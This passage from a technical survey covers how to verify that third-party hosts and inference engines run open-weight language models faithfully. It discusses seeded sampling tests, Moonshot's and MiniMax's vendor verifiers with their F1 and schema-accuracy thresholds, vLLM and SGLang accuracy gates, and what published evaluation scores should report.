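They also simulated a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the model's top 2 or top 32 choices, ignoring their probabilities. The method detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the top-2 version when the trusted runs came from several types of hardware. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved this, for the same reason that counting symptoms works better than comparing average scores.

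The test requires the model's weights, a seed that the customer can set and knowledge of the host's sampling code. At temperature 0 it needs no seed, because the tester only checks whether the host chose the top token. That makes spot checks possible today, although a dishonest host could run the full model only for requests at temperature 0. Karvonen and colleagues did not try the test with speculative decoding.

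Without a shared seed, the tester can still measure how improbable the host's tokens are under the trusted model. Detecting faults such as quantisation this way takes about five to ten times as many samples, and a host can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature.

The tester also has to decide which differences are acceptable. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Transformers differed from vLLM by about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left Transformers out of their main set of trusted runs. Including it would have made smaller faults harder to detect.

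### When a host differs but scores the same

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, needs log-probabilities only from the reference. It sent 12 prompts 50 times each to every host of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each prompt asks the model to choose a digit at random, sometimes with stated odds. The study then used KL divergence to compare how often each digit appeared with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own API. The 600 requests to each host cost about a third of a cent at DeepSeek's prices.

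DeepSeek's own service passed, and all six other hosts failed, even after a Holm correction. Yet all seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on GPQA Diamond, with overlapping confidence intervals. The hosts clearly produced different digits, but the test doesn't identify the cause. The released records omit the top-p setting, so different defaults could explain some of the results.

Wu and colleagues also looked for occasional large deviations in 20 texts of 500 tokens from each service. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation but the second-largest maximum, so an average would have made it look unusually faithful. DigitalOcean had the largest maximum. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench was 82.6% for the shortest tasks, compared with an average of 76.5% at five other services, but only 13.6% for the longest, compared with 28.2%. Of its 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, so slow service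 explains this pattern at least as well as rare faults, which would be expected to harm long tasks most.

Other tests are deliberately less sensitive. *KBF* (2026) checks for substituted models by asking questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. It raised no false alarms in 15 checks of unchanged services, but it flagged none of nine hosts, even though some used 8-bit or 4-bit versions. It suits customers who suspect that a host is serving a different model, but it is not suited to finding faulty kernels.

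*KBF* also found that a reference can change. After nine weeks, one Qwen3.5 service disagreed with its earlier answers 7.8% of the time, up from 1.7%. The developer's official API showed the same shift. A tester who compared a host's answers with the old reference answers could have blamed the host for a change the developer made.

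## Acceptance tests and reporting rules

An acceptance test checks an engine or a host before anyone relies on its results. Some developers of open-weight models publish one for companies that host their models, and engine projects run their own before each release. These tests are good at catching badly broken setups, but most would miss a quality loss of a few percentage points.

### Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier

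Moonshot AI released its *K2 Vendor Verifier* in 2025, after users complained that Kimi K2 handled tool calls unreliably at some hosts. The test replays 4,000 requests, each a conversation with a set of tools, and compares the host's responses with those of the official API. The official responses are used in place of an answer key, so if the official API called a tool, the host should call one too.

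The main measure is an F1 score for this decision. Here is an invented example:

| | Official API called a tool | Official API did not |
|---|---|---|
| Host called a tool | 1,050 | 200 |
| Host did not | 250 | 2,500 |

Precision is the share of the host's calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the host also made. F1 combines them:

precision = 1,050 / 1,250 = 84.0%

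recall = 1,050 / 1,300 = 80.8%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 82.4%

Even a perfect host would not score 100%, because the model samples its answers, which sometimes differ for the same request. Moonshot therefore ran the test on its own API several times. For the September 2025 version of K2, at a temperature of 0.6, the average F1 was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. For K2 Thinking, at a temperature of 1.0, the average was 76%, the lowest was 75.81% and the threshold is 73%.

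These averages mean that two official runs disagree on about 10% of the requests for the September model and on almost a quarter for K2 Thinking. This variation can hide a serious fault. If a host matched the official API except that it lost 9% of its tool calls at random, its F1 would fall from 84% to about 80%, at the threshold. But at that loss rate, fewer than 1% of 50-call agent tasks would finish without losing a call.

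The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls whose arguments fit the tool's definition. The table shows some of Moonshot's results from 15 November 2025.

| Model and service | Requests with a tool call | Schema accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 (September), Moonshot | 1,274 | 100 | – |
| K2 (September), Moonshot Turbo | 1,398 | 100 | at least 80 |
| K2 (September), vLLM | 1,325 | 76.00 | at least 80 |
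| K2 (September), SGLang | 1,269 | 73.13 | at least 80 |
| K2 (September), Groq | 1,042 | 100 | 69.52 |
| K2 (September), Nebius | 644 | 84.47 | 50.60 |
| K2 Thinking, Moonshot | 1,958 | 100 | – |
| K2 Thinking, vLLM | 2,128 | 87.22 | at least 73 |
| K2 Thinking, SGLang | 1,874 | 95.52 | at least 73 |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 3,657 | 83.05 | 68.10 |

Groq's calls were all valid, but it often called a tool when the official API didn't, or the reverse. vLLM and SGLang had the opposite problem with the September model. They met the F1 threshold, but about a quarter of their calls were invalid. Moonshot set no threshold for schema accuracy. Four hosts had similar schema accuracy, between 71.96% and 72.86%, probably because they also ran without constrained decoding. Moonshot recommends that hosts add it.

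F1 also depends on how many of the requests need a tool. A host that called a tool on all 4,000 K2 Thinking requests would have perfect recall and an F1 of about 66%, only seven points below the threshold and slightly below Chutes's score.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Because more than tool calls can go wrong, Moonshot released a broader test alongside Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. The table lists its six checks as Kimi's announcement describes them.

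| Check | Fault it should expose | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Host accepts unsuitable sampling settings | – |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Broken image input | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision (questions about images) | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, 32 runs | KV cache bugs and quantisation damage in long answers | 98.4 |
| Tool calls from the K2 verifier | Missing, unnecessary or invalid calls | – |
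| SWE-bench | Problems in complete coding tasks | – |

A host must pass the parameter check before moving on to the benchmarks. OCRBench takes about five minutes and gives an early warning of problems. The full sequence took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. Moonshot has not released the SWE-bench part because it depends on a separate environment for running code.

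Moonshot lists the official scores but doesn't say how close a host must come to them. For AIME, 32 runs of 30 problems give 960 answers, so chance would typically move the score by at most 0.4 points, and a host that scored 96% would almost certainly have a problem. With a single run, chance could typically move the score by as much as 2.3 points, so a score of 96% would be little evidence of a problem.

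Unlike a benchmark, the parameter check tests whether a host enforces the correct sampling settings. *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a version for the open-source evaluation program EvalScope, sends 55 short requests. The host must accept those with the correct temperature, top-p and penalties, and return HTTP 400 for those with wrong values. Timeouts and server errors don't count as rejections, so an unreliable host can't pass just because its requests fail.

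A host can fail this check and still run the model correctly. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* explains that the company uses Moonshot's settings as defaults for Kimi K2.5 but lets customers change them. This policy does not affect an evaluator who sends the right values. The check mainly protects users from mistakes like those behind many of K2 Thinking's odd scores.

### What hosts report about their own tests

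Moonshot promised to publish a leaderboard of hosts' results with the new verifier. Some hosts have also described their own tests. Fireworks, for example, reports that its Kimi K2.5 service matched the official API. According to a summary by Tabbit, the Fireworks service's tool-call F1 was 83.9%, compared with 84.0% on Kimi's model card.

Fireworks also found faults that benchmarks had missed:

- The model occasionally ended its output while still reasoning, so the tool call never came. Fireworks now blocks the end token during reasoning in such requests.
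- Some clients sent an empty reasoning field with earlier messages, and the template wrote the word "none" into the prompt.
- On launch day, an overloaded gateway returned a success code with an empty body. Clients took this for a valid response and didn't retry.

The tool-call test for Kimi K2.5 runs only with reasoning switched off, but Fireworks saw the most unstable output when the model combined reasoning with tool calls. Fireworks believes this instability comes from the model itself. If so, the test omits the mode in which the model is least reliable.

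Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* describes running the verifier early in development and again after making the service faster, which is a sensible routine for a new model. Baseten says most quality problems come from the software that formats prompts and parses output, not from quantisation. The company sells hosting and gives no counts, but its claim fits the large quality losses that template and parser errors have caused elsewhere.

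Independent comparisons are more convincing, but they are often too small to be conclusive. In *Moonshot vs Fireworks for Kimi K3 frontend agents*, Wang (2026) had an agent rebuild 20 web pages three times with each service. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average visual similarity to the originals differed by 0.004, with a 95% interval from 0.058 in Fireworks' favour to 0.054 in Moonshot's. This rules out a very large difference but not a moderate one. Wang also notes that the model names don't prove that both services used the same version of the weights.

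### Verifiers for other models

MiniMax publishes a similar verifier for its M2 and later models. It runs a small set of prompts ten times at each host, and MiniMax expects an F1 of at least 98% for tool-call decisions. This threshold makes the test much more sensitive than Moonshot's. A host whose F1 would otherwise be 99% could lose only about 2% of its calls before falling below it. MiniMax's prompts probably leave less doubt than Moonshot's about whether the model should call a tool, which is good for such a test.

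The tool also checks for specific faults. One check flags responses that contain reasoning but neither an answer nor a tool call. Another detects hosts that sort a tool's arguments alphabetically, which can confuse the model. A third checks for text in the wrong language, which can reveal a wrong top-k setting. In EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier*, for example, an answer to a Japanese question fails if it contains Russian letters.

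Some of MiniMax's thresholds are doubtful. The 40% threshold for the language check is too low to catch an incorrect top-k. In January 2026, M2.1 in vLLM passed the check 90% of the time with the correct top-k and 60% of the time without it. The schema threshold is too high. MiniMax expects about 98% from a correct deployment, but its own service scored 95.59% with M2.5 in April.

Developers without a verifier of their own can use *Vendor Verifier*, a general tool that applies Moonshot's two measures to any pair of services.

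### How engine projects test accuracy

Engine projects have a harder job than a single developer because every change to the code can affect hundreds of models. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (vLLM, 2026) describes three stages between a proposed change and a release. Automated tests catch faults that visibly break something, speed and accuracy benchmarks check for faults that don't, and the release team then decides whether to publish the version.

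The tolerance in vLLM's accuracy tests is wide. As of June 2026, a model passed by default if it scored at least 92% of a stored baseline, regardless of the number of questions, according to yongzhe2160cs (2026), in *[CI] Add opt-in statistically-calibrated lm-eval accuracy gate (Wilson lower bound)*. With a GSM8K baseline of 75.5%, the lowest passing score is 69.5%. The standard error on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so a version whose true score had fallen by four points would pass more than nine times out of ten. The change proposed there would add an optional threshold that depends on the number of questions.

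Some models have their own thresholds, which developers can change. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B scored between 91% and 92% on GSM8K after two changes to vLLM's speculative decoding, just below its 93% threshold. SandishKumarHN, a contributor, attributed the drop to a change in how often the main model accepted the proposed tokens, and suggested lowering the threshold to 91%. This explanation is weak because, in a correct implementation, the acceptance rate affects speed, and accuracy should change only through rounding. The drop could be chance, since the standard error is about 0.7 points. A better response than lowering the threshold would be to run the old and new versions on the same questions and count how many answers flip between right and wrong.

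SGLang relies partly on a nightly comparison of activations. By default, this test covers one model, GLM-5.1-FP8, and someone has to add each further model. It can detect numerical changes too small to affect a benchmark score. According to SGLang, developers can allow larger differences for quantised models, for example 0.01 for 8-bit weights.

SGLang strongly recommends that developers of new models run a set of benchmarks before releasing the weights and check that the scores match their internal results. The suggested commands use 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 200 each from GSM8K and HellaSwag. At a score of 90%, 200 questions give a standard error of 2.1 points, so a test of that size can detect a serious fault but not a loss of two or three points.

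llama.cpp's KL-divergence program gives its contributors a more direct check on the numbers, though not on the chat template.

Companies that adapt an engine to their own chips may add further tests. AWS runs benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU-Pro on its version of vLLM and separately compares individual tokens on fixed prompts. If the answers to some benchmark prompts deviate, a debugging tool passes those prompts to the token comparison.

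### Testing Kimi K3 before its release

Engine developers can test a new model properly only if they have the final files in time. For Kimi K3, vLLM's team suggested that Moonshot announce the model first and release the weights later. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. *A Preview of Production-Scale Kimi K3 Support on vLLM* (vLLM, 2026) explains that this schedule gave the project a fixed version of the model to test. Selected hosting companies also tried the code before the release.

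On release day, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reported 97.6% on GSM8K, 93.9% on GPQA Diamond, 88.9% on OCRBench and 81.8% on MMMU Pro Vision. The same post warned that K3 occasionally wrote a tool call in a format the parser didn't expect, which left the list of calls empty. The team advised users to check for this and retry, or to use constrained decoding. None of the four benchmarks tests tool calls, so their scores could not have revealed the problem.

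### Known faults and the tests that would catch them

The next table applies some of these tests to faults that reached users or appeared in controlled comparisons.

| Fault | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3's wrong attention layers in vLLM, HellaSwag nearly 30% lower | SGLang's 200 HellaSwag questions | Caught |
| Images missing at two hosts of MiniMax M3 | OCRBench | Caught |
| LMDeploy's extra BOS token, GSM8K down from 78.24% to 73.54% | vLLM's 8% tolerance | Missed, since 72.0% would pass |
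| Wrong position code in DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp | Comparison with DeepSeek's code | Missed |
| Wrong position code in DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp | Comparison with DeepSeek's published SWE-bench score | Caught |
| Zhipu's cache fault, 3 to 5 in 10,000 requests under load | Moonshot's 4,000 tool-call requests | Missed |

The HellaSwag test would have a good chance of catching the Gemma fault because the loss was large and SGLang's command puts 20 worked examples before each question, which makes the prompt longer than a short attention window.

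Zhipu's fault would affect only one or two of 4,000 requests even under the same load, and Moonshot's program sends only five requests at a time by default. Moonshot's prompts are also fairly short. In the public half of the K2 Thinking test, they average about 4,300 characters and never exceed 37,000, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. MiniMax's prompts average about 72,000 characters, so they are better suited to finding faults in long contexts.

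### Why a pass can mislead

A verifier that uses the developer's API as its reference is only as reliable as that API. In Moonshot's results for the September model, its Turbo service made 124 more tool calls than its standard service. Given their F1 score, the two services disagreed on at most about 530 requests, and chance would almost never split those disagreements so unevenly. The two official services apparently behaved differently, so no host could match both exactly.

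The test's prompts include earlier tool calls, and EvalScope found malformed JSON in a few of them. Its version of the test repairs these calls, so a host could receive slightly different requests from the two versions.

Moonshot also has a commercial interest. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the tool as a way to choose a host by performance as well as price, and in the same newsletter promotes the official API's advantage in tool calls. Anyone can rerun the public half of the test, so the incentive doesn't invalidate the results, but it matters when Moonshot decides what counts as correct. For example, its API includes the Enforcer, so a host that runs the weights faithfully without a similar constraint looks worse.

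Hosts can tune their systems to a public test. Keeping half of the requests private helps only a little, because a host receives every request when Moonshot tests it and could save them all. A dishonest host could then send recognised test requests to a better server. An honest host may fix only the faults that the verifier reveals and leave similar ones elsewhere. Evaluators can reduce both risks by adding their own requests and changing them regularly.

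A host that passes can still develop a fault the next day if it updates its engine, adopts a new attention kernel or switches to a different type of GPU. The full Kimi test is too expensive to run after every change, but evaluators can afford to run the parameter check and OCRBench each time. For hosted models, OpenRouter's board provides some continuous monitoring. An evaluator who needs to trust a particular result should still test the host shortly before and after the main run.

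### How often papers name the engine

Readers can't judge these risks if a paper doesn't say how its authors ran the model. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers accepted at five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2023 to 2025. They used a language model to identify 9,018 in which researchers had run open-weight models themselves.

Of these, 2,257 offered no code, and only 820 (36%) named the engine. Another 460 papers linked to GitHub pages that were empty or deleted, or that contained only documentation, and 180 of those papers named the engine. That leaves 1,717 papers, or 19% of the total, with neither usable code nor a named engine.

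The papers with code were better, but 1,778 of the 5,638 working GitHub repositories didn't list the software they needed. Even a complete list may not be enough, because it can include the version of vLLM but not the chat template, attention kernel or length limit the researchers used. Pape and colleagues checked samples of the language model's classifications by hand, so the overall results are probably right even if some papers were misclassified.

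### What a published score should state

The following list draws mainly on Pape and colleagues' recommendations and on the record that Verma proposes for each run.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version of the weights, precision and any quantised file |
| Engine, if self-run | Name, version, hardware, number of GPUs, attention kernel, caching, batching and speculative decoding |
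| Host, if rented | Host, router, model identifier, date, routing rules, retries and fallbacks |
| Prompt | Versions of the template and tokeniser, which program applied the template, and the parsers |
| Sampling | Every setting, including penalties, reasoning mode and seed |
| Length | Output cap, context window and share of answers cut off |
| Benchmark | Version, question IDs, answer extraction and scoring rule |
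| Result | Number of runs, uncertainty, score for each question and treatment of failed requests |

A host's customers can't fill in the engine row. Pape and colleagues therefore ask hosts to return a system fingerprint, an identifier that changes whenever the host changes its setup. If a host doesn't return one, they recommend repeating important tests and describing the result as valid only for the time of measurement. They also suggest that, where possible, leaderboards run models in both a reference implementation and a fast engine and publish the difference.

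Verma advises evaluators to create the record before the run, because people who reconstruct it afterwards may miss the setting that changed the score. The record should identify the weights by a fixed revision rather than a label such as "main", which can later refer to different files. Evaluators should also keep the raw answers and read a sample of the correct, incorrect and unreadable ones before they accept the total.

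Such a record lets someone else repeat the test under the same conditions, but it doesn't guarantee the same text. Verma says the evaluator would also have to save the order of the requests, the engine's batches and its cache state to guarantee that.
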